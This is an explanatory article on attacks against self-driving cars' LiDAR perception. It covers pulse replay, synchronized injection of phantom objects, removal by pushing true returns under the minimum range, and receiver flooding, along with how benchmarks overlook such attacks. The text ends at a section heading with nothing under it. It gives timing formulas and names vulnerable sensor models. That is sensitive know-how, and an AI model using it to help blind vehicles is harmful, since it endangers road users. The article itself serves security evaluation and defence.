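# LiDAR attacks from outside the vehicle and the testing of self-driving perception

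## How does a self-driving car see with LiDAR, and what counts as an attack on it?

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) measures distance with laser light. A sensor fires a short pulse, detects the reflection and computes the distance from the delay. Many self-driving vehicles carry a LiDAR sensor on the roof to locate cars, cyclists and pedestrians in three dimensions.

People outside the vehicle can interfere with its LiDAR measurements by sending their own light into the sensor. They can make a car appear in the data when the road is empty, or make a real car vanish from the data, without access to the vehicle's software. Most published tests of that software nevertheless use recordings from sensors that nobody has tampered with.

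### From a pulse of light to a point cloud

The distance *d* to an object follows from the round-trip time *t* of the pulse and the speed of light *c*:

*d* = *ct* / 2

The division by two accounts for the light travelling out and back. Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so an echo from a car 15 metres away travels 30 metres and arrives after about 100 nanoseconds. An error of one nanosecond moves the measured point by about 15 centimetres. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) describes a LiDAR chip that samples the incoming light once per nanosecond. Sampling at that rate would by itself measure distance in steps of 15 centimetres, so the chip estimates the peak of the echo from three neighbouring samples, which reduces the steps to one centimetre.

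The formula gives the right distance only if the light that arrives is the sensor's own. The basic design doesn't check this, and Nonaka and colleagues point out that any light arriving while the receiver is active looks like a legitimate echo. If light from another source arrives after 80 nanoseconds and is recorded as the echo, the sensor places the point at 12 metres instead of 15. Some newer sensors make such a substitution harder by varying when they fire (timing randomization) or marking their pulses (pulse fingerprinting).

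Each echo the sensor detects is called a return. The sensor fires at predetermined angles, so it can locate each return in space from the pulse's direction and the measured distance. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) describes each point by its three coordinates and the brightness of the returning light. All the returns from one scan form a point cloud.

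The LiDAR sensor behind the Waymo Open Dataset, a large public collection of driving recordings, has 64 beams stacked vertically, takes a measurement every 0.1358 degrees around the circle and completes ten scans a second, according to *ATLAS*, a benchmark for LiDAR attacks (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026). Each scan therefore covers roughly 170,000 directions. These spread apart with distance, so a car 1.8 metres wide spans about 50 columns of points at 15 metres but only about 13 at 60 metres. A car half hidden behind another yields fewer points still. Sun and colleagues put a fully visible car just ahead at about 2,000 points, but the software also has to recognise cars that return far fewer.

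### From the point cloud to the brakes

A detector, which is a trained neural network, turns the point cloud into labelled boxes. Sun and colleagues distinguish three kinds of detector by how they handle the points. Some flatten the cloud into a top-down grid (Apollo 5.0, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu), some divide space into small cells or columns (PointPillars, which the driving platform Autoware adopted), and some work on the points directly (PointRCNN). In all three, each box has a position, a length, width and height, a heading, a class such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score.

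Several more steps come between drawing a box around an object and braking. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, describe the usual sequence. Sensor fusion combines the output of the LiDAR, cameras and radar. Tracking links boxes from one scan to the next so the software can follow a car over time, and prediction extends each track into the near future. The planner then chooses a path and a speed, and the controller carries them out using the steering, throttle and brakes. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes perception as the primary source of information for navigation, so planning and control cannot work properly if it fails.

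A false box must therefore pass through later stages before it affects how the car drives. Suppose the detector reports a nonexistent car close ahead. If fusion gives the camera evidence more weight than the LiDAR, the error stops there. If the LiDAR gets more weight and the box persists, the planner treats it as an obstacle and brakes. A failure to detect a real car passes through the same steps and can cause a collision. For this reason, Zhang, Luo and colleagues warn against treating a successful attack on one component as proof of harm to the whole vehicle.

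How long an error lasts also matters. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (February 2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues took 20 metres as the braking distance at 60 km/h. A vehicle at that speed covers 20 metres in 1.2 seconds, during which a LiDAR running at ten scans a second completes about twelve scans. A detector that misses a car in a single scan loses a tenth of a second, but if it misses the car in twelve scans in a row, the vehicle has already travelled the distance it needed to stop.

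### How researchers score a detector

Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that human annotators have drawn around the real objects. They measure how closely two boxes match using intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume the boxes share divided by the total volume they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

If a car is 4.5 metres long and the predicted box is the right size but half a metre too far away, the two boxes share 4.0 metres of length and together cover 5.0, so the IoU is 0.8. With an error of one metre, the IoU is 3.5 / 5.5, or 0.64. KITTI, an older and widely used driving dataset, requires an IoU above 0.7 for cars, so the first box counts as a correct detection, while the second counts as a false box and the car as missed. The limit on the distance error in this example is just under 80 centimetres,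 which corresponds to a timing error of a little over five nanoseconds.

Once each box is marked right or wrong, precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. If a scene holds four cars and the detector draws five boxes, of which three match, precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4. A stricter confidence threshold would remove some boxes, usually raising precision and lowering recall, so both ratios are needed to judge a detector.

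Average precision combines precision and recall into one number. If the five boxes are ranked by confidence and the first, second and fourth are correct, precision is 1/1 at the first correct box, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The car the detector never found contributes zero, so the average over the four cars is 0.69. Benchmarks differ in the details of the averaging. Researchers compute average precision over a whole test set for each object class, and the mean over the classes is the mean average precision, or mAP.

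The score depends on how strictly the test measures overlap. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists PointPillars at 77.57% for cars on KITTI when the boxes must overlap in three dimensions, and at 86.76% when only their outlines seen from above must overlap.

mAP on its own is poorly suited to measuring attacks because it spreads each error over the entire test set. Suppose a detector finds all 1,000 cars in a test set without a single false box. If it also reports one phantom (an object that appears in the data but does not exist at that place) with the highest confidence of all, average precision falls by less than one percentage point. On the road, that phantom could make the vehicle brake hard. Studies of attacks therefore also report an attack success rate, the share of attacked targets for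 which the intended false or missed detection occurs.

### Three places to interfere

An attacker can interfere with the scene in front of the sensor, the sensor's measurement of that scene, or the file that the detector reads.

Much of the early research altered the digital input by adding, deleting or shifting points in a recorded point cloud until the detector failed. This finds weaknesses in the network, but Cheng and colleagues object that many such changes have no physical counterpart. Nobody can move an arbitrary point by a few centimetres on a real road, and anyone who can edit the data inside the vehicle has already broken into its computer.

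Placing a specially shaped object in the scene requires no such break-in. *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020), by James Tu and colleagues, describes an object that hides a whole car from the detector when placed on its roof. The method starts from a simple 3D shape, simulates the returns it would produce, and adjusts it until the detector's confidence in the car below is as low as possible. Tu and colleagues add that something similar could happen without an attacker, since people carry furniture and sports equipment on their roofs. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) reports a small road trial of a 3D-printed object. Apollo's LiDAR software missed the object in all 36 frames recorded from a moving car, but it also missed an ordinary box in 6 of 18.

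In both of these object attacks, the sensor works correctly. It accurately measures points on the surface of a real object, and the detector makes the mistake.

A sensor-level attack changes the measurement itself, before any software interprets it. Attackers usually use laser light, although Zhang, Luo and colleagues also list electromagnetic interference with the sensor's electronics. The detector can work exactly as trained and still report a car that is not there, because the points in the scan look like one. Better training may teach a network to recognise a car with a strange object on its roof, but it cannot recover a car from a scan that holds no returns from that car, unless earlier scans or other sensors supply the missing evidence.

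The categories can overlap. Sun and colleagues discuss Adv-LiDAR, a 2019 attack that targeted the sensor by using a laser to place false points, and exploited the network by optimising those points against a particular detector.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether attacks using objects or lasers deserve more attention. Cheng and colleagues consider objects the greater threat because weather and sensor noise limit laser attacks, which are also hard to reproduce outside controlled conditions. However, Sato and colleagues had by then used lasers to attack the LiDAR of a vehicle driving at 60 km/h, which weakens the argument about controlled conditions but not the one about weather.

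### Injection and removal

Sensor-level attacks on object detection have two goals. An injection attack adds false returns so that the detector outputs a false box, in the terms of the scoring above, where there is no object. A removal attack suppresses true returns so that the detector misses an object that is there.

False points do not always make the detector report a phantom car. When Sun and colleagues replayed false points without arranging them to resemble anything in particular, the attack worked against Apollo 5.0 but not effectively against PointPillars or PointRCNN. Removing points does not always hide a real car either, since a car that has lost half its returns may still have enough left for the detector to find it. Results that count points are therefore not directly comparable with results that count objects.

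Injecting a phantom can also hide part of the real scene behind it. A real object normally blocks the laser from reaching whatever is behind it. The simulation in *ATLAS* applies the same rule to false returns, so a false return usually replaces a true one that is farther away in the same direction.

### Two meanings of "black-box"

Papers on these attacks often call them "black-box", and the word has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

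In machine learning, "black-box" describes how much an attacker knows about the model. The US standards agency NIST's classification of attacks on machine-learning systems (2025) defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge but may be able to send inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between. Sun and colleagues use "black-box" in this sense but more strictly, since their attacker has no access to the model or to the rest of the perception system. This fits a roadside attack, because nobody at the roadside can submit trial scans to a passing car's detector.

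Sato and colleagues apply the same three terms to the sensor. In their usage, a white-box attack requires knowledge of the LiDAR's scan pattern and the sensor's current position in it. A gray-box attack uses knowledge of the scan timing, and a black-box attack needs no synchronisation with the scan. Zhang, Luo and colleagues similarly classify attacks on radar by whether the attacker knows the parameters of the transmitted signal.

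The two kinds of knowledge vary independently, as four laser attacks show:

| Attack | Knowledge of the detector | Knowledge of the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-LiDAR (injection) | Full | Scan pattern and current position |
| Injection by Sun and colleagues | None | Scan pattern and current position |
| Adaptive high-frequency removal, by Sato and colleagues | None | Scan timing |
| High-frequency removal, an earlier attack by Sato's group | None | No scan timing |

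Zhang, Panse and colleagues call the attacks in *ATLAS* black-box because the attacker never accesses the detector. Their threat model assumes that the attacker synchronises with the LiDAR and relies on published scan patterns, and their removal attack copies the adaptive method in the third row. Sensor researchers would therefore call the benchmark's injection attack white-box and its removal attack gray-box. Both usages are correct, but a reader who knows only one will misjudge how much the attacker has to find out.

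It is clearer to use "black-box" only for the detector and to state the attacker's knowledge of the sensor separately, because different measures protect the two. Keeping the network secret would hinder an attack like Adv-LiDAR, which needed the model's parameters, but not the other three attacks in the table. Timing randomization removes the predictable scan that synchronised attacks depend on, however much the attacker knows about the detector.

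## Why is perception mostly tested on data from sensors working normally?

Researchers score most LiDAR detectors on four public collections of driving recordings: KITTI, nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and the Waymo Open Dataset. They use these collections to compare detectors in ordinary traffic, and Zhang, Panse and colleagues point out that such testing largely assumes the sensor's measurements are trustworthy. Newer benchmarks degrade the recordings with simulated snow, noise or missing points, but very few insert a convincing false car or completely delete a real one.

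### Recording ordinary traffic

KITTI is the oldest of the four. Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun (*Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?*, 2012) put cameras and a 64-beam LiDAR on a station wagon and drove it around a mid-size city, through rural areas and on highways. They collected about three terabytes of data and kept a small part. For object detection, an algorithm chose images one at a time, favouring those with many unobstructed objects and a wide mix of headings. Hired annotators then drew 3D boxes around the cars, pedestrians and cyclists, using the laser points alongside the camera images.

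The later collections are larger and cover the full circle around the vehicle. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues recorded 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each for *nuScenes* (2019), using six cameras, five radars and one LiDAR. They recorded in Boston and Singapore, chosen for their dense traffic and difficult driving, according to *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021). *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019) introduced the Waymo Open Dataset, which has 1,150 scenes of the same length from urban and suburban areas. Argoverse 2 reaches farther than nuScenes, with objects up to 200 metres away and labels ten times a second, according to the detector paper *LION* (2024).

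The nuScenes and Waymo datasets are big for training a neural network, but they cover little driving time. At 20 seconds a scene, nuScenes holds about 5.6 hours and the Waymo set about 6.4. An event that happens once in a thousand hours of driving will most likely appear in neither. Brief events can also go unlabelled. The nuScenes LiDAR completes 20 scans a second, but annotators labelled only one scan every half second, so a disturbance lasting 0.4 seconds can begin and end between two labelled scans.

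Some difficult measurements were removed on purpose. For two of KITTI's camera tasks, depth and motion estimation, Geiger and colleagues deleted ambiguous regions such as windows and fences by hand and dropped badly lit scenes such as tunnels. This was reasonable, because an answer can't be graded against a reference that may itself be wrong. They don't describe the same deletions for object detection. Still, *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the data in large driving datasets as often "meticulously cleaned" and argues that such data cannot show how reliable a detector will be on the road.

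### Labels and scores that trust the sensor

The LiDAR usually supplies both the detector's input and the evidence for the right answer. According to *KITTI-360 Dataset*, on the KITTI Vision Benchmark Suite website, the laser scanner and a GPS system provide accurate ground truth. If interference shifted every return from a car one metre farther away, the annotator would draw the box one metre too far away, and a detector that repeated the error would be scored as correct. Camera images would help an annotator notice a phantom car, because they would show an empty road, but they are much less useful for noticing a small distance error.

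The Waymo scoring rules could hide the effect of a removal attack. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) explains that the easier of two difficulty levels covers boxes with more than five LiDAR points and the harder level covers boxes with at least one. This is fair on clean data, since no LiDAR detector can find a car that returned nothing. But if someone applied the same rule to a scan after a removal attack, a car left with no points would no longer count as an object, and the detector's score would not drop for missing it. A test of removal therefore has to keep the boxes from the untouched scan, as Kong and colleagues do when they simulate missing returns from dark vehicles.

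The datasets also use different criteria for a correct box. Waymo applies KITTI's IoU limit for cars to all vehicles, and both use 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. nuScenes measures the distance between the centres of the predicted and true boxes, seen from above, and averages the score over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. Argoverse 2 uses a similar score. If the predicted box for a 4.5-metre car is 1.5 metres too far away, it fails on KITTI but passes two of the four nuScenes limits. An attack that displaces an object without hiding it could therefore look more harmful on one leaderboard than on another.

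All four rank detectors by average accuracy, so rare but dangerous mistakes barely affect the rankings. In the *ATLAS* attack simulations, one detector's mean average precision (mAP) fell by only 0.3 points even though it reported 54% of the phantoms as real vehicles.

### Benchmarks that degrade the data

Data from bad weather and sensor faults is hard to collect in quantity. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) describes DENSE, a dataset of about 12,000 samples that researchers collected by driving more than 10,000 kilometres in northern Europe, plus 1,500 from a fog chamber. Such datasets also come from different cities, vehicles and sensors than the training data, so it is hard to tell whether the fog or the new city caused a detector to fail.

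Simulation avoids that confusion, because the scene stays the same and only the damage changes. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) applies up to 27 types of damage, or "corruptions", each at five severities, to the validation sets of KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo, producing KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. The corruptions cover weather, sensor noise, motion, changes to individual objects and misalignment between sensors. For snow, rain and fog, the paper uses physical models of how particles scatter laser light. Other simulations are cruder. For strong sunlight, for example, it adds random noise to the points that lie towards the sun.

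The table gives scores from Dong and colleagues for two LiDAR detectors, PointPillars and the newer CenterPoint. The KITTI-C column shows average precision for cars, and the nuScenes-C columns show mAP over ten classes, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Condition | PointPillars, KITTI-C | PointPillars, nuScenes-C | CenterPoint, nuScenes-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 78.41 | 27.69 | 59.28 |
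| Snow | 36.47 | 27.57 | 55.90 |
| Fog | 64.28 | 24.49 | 43.78 |
| Interference between LiDARs | 70.85 | 25.92 | 56.64 |
| Points missing from a random area | 70.28 | 24.14 | 56.28 |
| Part of the field of view lost | not tested | 8.87 | 20.84 |
| Error in correcting for the car's own motion | not tested | 3.85 | 11.02 |
| Average over all corruptions tested | 65.48 | 23.42 | 49.81 |

On average, the corruptions lower these detectors' scores by about 15 to 16% from their clean-data level, but the effect varies widely. Errors in correcting for the car's own motion distort the whole scan and lower CenterPoint's score by more than 80%. Snow lowered PointPillars' score by more than half on KITTI-C but barely changed it on nuScenes-C. Dong and colleagues think detectors trained on nuScenes are more robust because their training data already include bad weather such as rain. If so, a detector's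 resistance to a disturbance depends heavily on whether its training data included something similar, and the standard training sets contain no known attacks.

*Robo3D* covers similar ground with eight corruptions at three severities, applied to four datasets. Its authors measure resilience as the share of clean accuracy that a detector keeps:

resilience = average accuracy over the three severities / clean accuracy

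Averaged over the eight corruptions, seven detectors kept 75 to 83% of their accuracy on KITTI data, and five kept 72 to 77% on nuScenes data.

The two benchmarks measure robustness differently, so their findings can both be true even though they appear to disagree. Dong and colleagues compared scores on corrupted data and found that detectors with high clean accuracy also score higher there. Kong and colleagues compared the proportion of its clean score that each detector keeps, and found that this stays flat or even falls as clean accuracy rises. In *Robo3D*'s nuScenes results, the most accurate version of CenterPoint kept 75% of a clean score of 50.3, or about 38, while a version of PointPillars kept 77% of 43.3, or about 33.

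Researchers still use these tests in 2026. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) reports results on KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, and *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) uses the *Robo3D* data. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) extended the approach to detectors that combine LiDAR with cameras, and *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) uses it to test a fusion method that can handle a missing or corrupted sensor. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) tests a complete LiDAR blackout, a narrowed field of view and simulated snow that adds false points.

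*Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) pairs every clean frame with a copy corrupted by one of six types of damage. Its method raised the average precision of SECOND, a LiDAR detector, from 62.17 to 67.10 for cars in the corrupted KITTI frames. The test scores all six types together, so it doesn't show whether the detector improved against every type or only some.

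Fewer papers study deliberate manipulation. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests detectors against coordinated changes to point clouds from nuScenes and Waymo. As with other edits to recorded data, a laser may be unable to produce these changes.

### Random damage and organised damage

A detector recognises a car by the arrangement of its points. Most simulated noise destroys such arrangements, whereas an injection attack is meant to create one. To imitate interference between LiDARs, Kong and colleagues pick points at random and move each by its own large random offset. A detector can ignore many of the resulting scattered points because they don't form the outline of anything. An attacker could use fewer points and place them all where the visible surfaces of a car would be. Sun and colleagues got weak results when they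 attacked PointPillars and PointRCNN with unarranged points, which is consistent with this explanation.

Missing points raise a similar issue. In its "incomplete echo" test, *Robo3D* deletes 75, 85 or 95% of the returns from vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles. PointRCNN kept 88% of its accuracy on the KITTI version, but the test is milder than a removal attack that empties the entire sector. The deletions are random, so a car that gave 2,000 returns still has about 100 after the most severe version, spread over its whole surface, whereas the attack would leave none. The 88% also overstates how well the detector handles the deletions if the average includes pedestrians, whose points the test leaves alone.

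Losing part of the field of view is the nearest equivalent to an emptied sector, and it lowered CenterPoint's score on nuScenes-C by about 65%. Much of that drop was unavoidable, because annotated objects remain in the part of the scene that the sensor no longer covers. The score reflects how much evidence was lost but doesn't measure whether the software detected the gap, which matters more for a vehicle that could slow down in response.

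KITTI-C also leaves out duration. According to Dong and colleagues, KITTI frames come without timestamps, so KITTI-C cannot represent a phantom that stays in place for two seconds as the car approaches. *Robo3D* applies its corruptions one at a time and lists the absence of combined corruptions as a limitation.

These benchmarks remain useful for the conditions they were designed to represent. Dong and colleagues report that detectors perform consistently on their simulated weather and on real bad weather. A good score in simulated snow is evidence of how a detector will perform in real snow, but it gives little reason to expect the detector to reject a well-formed phantom.

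### Glass, bright signs and other LiDARs

Some organised errors occur without an attacker. Glass can act as a mirror for laser light. Suppose a pulse hits a shop window 8 metres away, bounces to a parked car 6 metres from the glass and returns by the same route. The sensor calculates position from the direction in which it fired and the total travel time, so it places the car 14 metres away in that direction, 6 metres behind the window. Because the returns come from a real car, they can have the shape of one, and the reflected car will move if the real car does. Such a reflection is much more like an injected phantom than random noise is.

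Road signs cause a different problem because many have a coating that reflects light back towards its source to help drivers read them at night. The echo can be strong enough to spill into the measurements for neighbouring directions, which makes the sign look larger or surrounds it with false points. Neither the 27 corruptions of Dong and colleagues nor the eight in *Robo3D* include a mirror image in glass or a halo around a sign, so their loss figures don't cover these errors.

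Interference between LiDARs, often called crosstalk, is better documented. *Robo3D* reproduces a recording from a 64-beam sensor with false points caused by another sensor of the same type operating nearby, but its figures for detector accuracy come from the random simulation described above. Detectors kept 90 to 99% of their accuracy on KITTI data, where Kong and colleagues disturbed at most about 1% of the points, and 77 to 84% on nuScenes data, where they disturbed 3 to 12%. Because the share of disturbed points differed, these figures do not show that one kind of sensor or detector suffers more from real interference. Detectors also varied widely under the crosstalk simulation of Dong and colleagues. On KITTI-C, SECOND dropped from 81.59 to 80.24, while 3DSSD, a detector built for efficiency, dropped from 80.03 to 46.49.

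Returns can also disappear by accident. *Robo3D* includes a real example of a black car that sent back almost no light, and it describes dust and insects that collect on the sensor and block its beams until someone cleans it. To the detector, the black car resembles the target of a removal attack. A developer who expected no attacks could therefore still have good reasons to test for objects with no returns.

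### What mileage can and cannot prove

Developers could try to settle the matter by driving a long way without an accident. Statistics gives a simple rule for how much this proves. Let *p* be the probability of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of *N* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The largest *p* that remains plausible at the 95% level is the one for which this probability is just 5%:

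(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives an upper bound of *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *N*, or about 3/*N*. After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, and a single failure raises the bound to roughly 4.7/*N*.

The rule requires independent trials, which driving data rarely provide. The validation part of the Waymo dataset has 202 scenes of about 200 frames each, about 40,000 frames in total. If a detector made no dangerous error in any of them, treating every frame as a trial would give an upper bound of 0.007% on the rate of such errors. But frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. Counting each scene as one trial gives a bound of 1.5%, about 200 times higher.

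The trials must also resemble the conditions in which the vehicle will operate. For weather or stray reflections, a developer can at least approximate those conditions by driving in the right places and seasons. The nuScenes and Waymo recordings together contain about 12 hours of driving. Even if someone checked every scan and found no serious anomaly, the upper bound on the rate of such anomalies would be one every four hours, assuming the scenes were a random sample of traffic.

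Attacks break the requirement altogether. The risk from an attack over a given distance is the product of two probabilities:

P(harm) = P(attack) × P(harm given an attack)

If a fleet drives ten million kilometres without being attacked, that distance provides some evidence about how likely an attack was during that period, but none about how the perception system performs under attack. Attacks can also suddenly become more likely, for example when somebody publishes a cheaper method, and past mileage offers no protection against that.

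An attacker also chooses the circumstances. A detector that fails at one road position in 10,000 would have an average failure rate of 0.01% in ordinary driving, but someone who knows the position could wait there and cause a failure every time. Real attackers know less than this, particularly if they cannot see the detector's output, so the example is an upper limit on what they could do. It still shows why the average failure rate in normal traffic is the wrong measure of the risk from an attack.

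The 3/*N* rule applies again when a tester carries out the attacks. If 300 independent attempts with a stated attack budget all fail, the success rate of that attack under those conditions is probably below 1%. The bound does not cover a stronger laser, another distance or a more effective arrangement of points.

### What developers may test in private

Zhang, Panse and colleagues claim that researchers typically evaluate perception on clean benchmark data. The datasets and benchmarks above support this for published research. They are much weaker evidence about vehicles already on the road, because a company does not have to use the dataset it shares with others to approve its own software. Waymo and Google researchers presented the Waymo Open Dataset as a way to bring outside research closer to real driving problems. Its leaderboard ranks the detectors that people submit, but does not show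 which tests Waymo's own vehicles must pass.

Waymo, Zoox or Baidu could replay private recordings with false returns added, switch off a sensor during a drive, or aim lasers at their own vehicles on a closed track. Switching off a sensor is an example of fault injection, which means deliberately causing a fault to see how the system responds. None of this work would appear in public benchmarks. Companies also have a reason to keep the results private, since a list of successful attacks would help an attacker. The lack of a published test is therefore weak evidence that nobody performed one.

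An outsider cannot count an unpublished test in a company's favour either. A developer's general statement that it tests sensor faults or takes security seriously is not enough, because a test with a disconnected LiDAR reveals little about how the vehicle handles a LiDAR that reports a car that isn't there. Useful evidence would include the manipulation, the attack budget, the number of trials and what the vehicle did. Baidu's Apollo is a partial exception to the secrecy, because outside researchers were able to attack version 5.0 of its perception software. Their results describe that version but do not show how Baidu tests internally or how its current vehicles would respond.

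## How can someone outside the car change what its LiDAR reports?

A LiDAR sensor calculates distance from the delay between firing a laser pulse and detecting its reflection. An outsider with a laser can change the delay the sensor measures, but usually not the direction in which it places a point. In the attack model in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023), a false point can move only along the line on which the sensor fired.

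The false light also has to be stronger than the true echo. Several pulses may reach the receiver after one firing, and *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2023) lists six spinning sensors or sensor families that all report the strongest pulse by default. An attacker can outshine an echo from a distance because an ordinary surface scatters the sensor's light in all directions and sends little of it back, whereas a laser pointed at the sensor delivers its light directly. The laser must match the sensor's wavelength, since the receiver filters out most other light.

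### Replaying a pulse

The simplest injection attack catches a pulse from the sensor and sends a copy back. If the attacker is at distance *a*, the pulse needs a time *a*/*c* to arrive and the copy needs the same time to return. With an extra delay δ before the reply, the sensor records the distance

*d* = *a* + *c*δ / 2

An attacker 30 metres away who replays a LiDAR pulse at once creates a point at 30 metres, and one who waits 100 nanoseconds creates a point at 45 metres. Replay cannot place a phantom nearer than the attacker, at 15 metres for example, because the attacker would have to reply before the pulse arrived.

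According to Sato and colleagues, the first published LiDAR attack, in 2015, worked by replay. The phantom could appear only in the attacker's direction, so the attacker's own equipment would stand between the car and the phantom. They consider the method of little use on a road for that reason. Its advantage is that the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the scan pattern, because each LiDAR pulse triggers its own reply.

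### Predicting the next pulse

To place a phantom nearer, the attacker has to send light before the sensor's pulse arrives. Suppose the sensor fires at time *T* and the attacker, at distance *a*, wants a point at distance *d*. The false light must reach the sensor at *T* + 2*d*/*c*. It spends *a*/*c* on the way, so it has to leave at

*T* + (2*d* − *a*) / *c*

To make a phantom object appear 10 metres from the sensor, an attacker 30 metres away must send a laser pulse 33 nanoseconds before the sensor fires. The attacker therefore has to predict when the sensor will fire, because waiting to detect its pulse would be too late.

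Older spinning sensors are predictable because they repeat the same sequence of firings on every turn. An attacker who knows the sequence and detects one pulse can work out where the sensor is in its scan and when it will fire each later pulse. This technique, called synchronized injection, can also create phantoms in directions other than the attacker's, because the sensor assigns each return to the angle at which it has just fired, even if the light entered from somewhat to the side. Sato and colleagues placed false points across more than 80 degrees on the VLP-16, a 16-beam sensor from the American manufacturer Velodyne.

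Small timing errors remain. Sato and colleagues describe each false point by the distance the attacker intended plus three errors along the beam:

recorded distance = intended distance + *e*(scan) + *e*(point) + *e*(randomization)

The first error is the same for every point in a scan and makes the whole phantom jump back and forth between scans. They measured it at about 35 centimetres, or a little over two nanoseconds. The second differs from point to point and roughens the phantom's surface by about 10 centimetres. Neither error is large enough to destroy the outline of a car. The third is zero on the VLP-16 but can be many metres on newer sensors.

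Some sensors limit synchronized injection by accident. Velodyne's VLP-32c fires two beams at once, and a broad false pulse reaches the receivers for both. Sato and colleagues found that false points on this sensor always appeared in pairs at the same distance, so they could not draw an arbitrary shape. They measured injection on seven sensors, and only the VLP-16 allowed a freely chosen shape. Most earlier injection research had used the VLP-16 or assumed its weaknesses in simulation. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) still makes this assumption. Its attack on the software a vehicle uses to work out its own position requires a known scan pattern, and the paper acknowledges that newer sensors may resist it.

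### Moving true returns to where the software discards them

An attacker can use the same forecast to make an object disappear. LiDAR measures very short distances poorly, and reflections from the vehicle's own body would clutter the scan, so the sensor or the driving software discards returns below a minimum distance. The manufacturers in Cao and colleagues' list recommend minimums between 40 centimetres and one metre. The driving platforms Apollo and Autoware apply their own minimums, from zero to two metres depending on the sensor.

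In the removal attack that Cao and colleagues developed, false light arrives almost immediately after the sensor fires. If it is stronger than the true echo, the sensor drops the echo and reports a point a few tens of centimetres away, which the software then deletes. The pedestrian or car that produced the echo leaves no trace in the point cloud, and neither does anything else in that direction. Cao and colleagues give the width of the gap at distance *d* for an attack that covers an angle Δθ:

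width = 2*d* sin(Δθ / 2)

At a distance of 10 metres, the 45 degrees they reached on a VLP-16 is a gap about 7.7 metres wide, or more than two traffic lanes.

This attack tolerates much larger timing errors than injecting a phantom car, whose points must be placed to within a fraction of a metre. To delete a point, the attacker only has to make it appear anywhere closer than the minimum distance. The attacker needs no knowledge of the detector, but does have to know the sensor model, its scan pattern and roughly which driving software the vehicle runs, because the software sets the distance below which points are discarded. Manuals and open-source code provide all of this information.

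The attack fails if either of its two conditions is not met. Hesai's XT32 measures down to zero distance, so the sensor itself has no minimum range to exploit, although the driving software might still apply one. Every sensor in Cao and colleagues' list can also report two returns per pulse instead of only the strongest. In that mode, the true echo could survive as the second return, provided the false light did not swamp the receiver and the software used both returns.

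An earlier proposed removal attack targets the detector instead. It keeps the true returns and adds up to 200 false points inside the space a car occupies, where a real car returns almost nothing, so that the detector no longer recognises the points as a car.

### Flooding the receiver

An attacker can also remove real points without predicting when the sensor will fire. The attacker sends pulses so frequently that at least one reaches the receiver after every firing, and the sensor records that pulse instead of the true echo. Because the attacker doesn't know when the sensor fired, the delay is random, so the false point appears at a random distance along the beam. Points that fall outside the sensor's minimum and maximum distances are discarded, and the rest remain as scattered noise.

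If the random distances are spread evenly over 150 metres and the target is a 4.5-metre car that normally gives 2,000 returns, about 3% of the false points, or 60, would land within the car's length by chance. They would be scattered through its interior rather than on its surface. Unlike the previous attack, flooding leaves points in the sector, but it destroys the arrangement a detector uses to recognise a car. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the result as nearly random noise, without the structure needed to recover the original scene from the point cloud alone.

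An older form of flooding used a continuous beam instead of pulses. It needed so much sustained power that its published demonstration hid only a metal plate about 40 centimetres across, for less than four seconds. Pulses are more effective because they concentrate the same energy into brief, strong flashes.

Flooding needs the right wavelength and a clear line of sight, and it works best in the middle of the attacked sector. In Sato and colleagues' measurements on the VLP-16, nearly all points at the centre disappeared, with a smaller share disappearing towards either side. They describe this with a removal probability for each horizontal angle. A test that uses these probabilities is more realistic than one that deletes every point inside a sharp boundary.

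The wavelength requirement can make a sensor look more secure than it is. Flooding altered only 28 points on an Ouster OS1-32, which Sato and colleagues attribute to the sensor's unusual wavelength, for which they had no suitable laser. An attacker with the right laser might alter many more points, so the result is weak evidence that the sensor's design resists flooding.

### Why timing randomization stops prediction but not flooding

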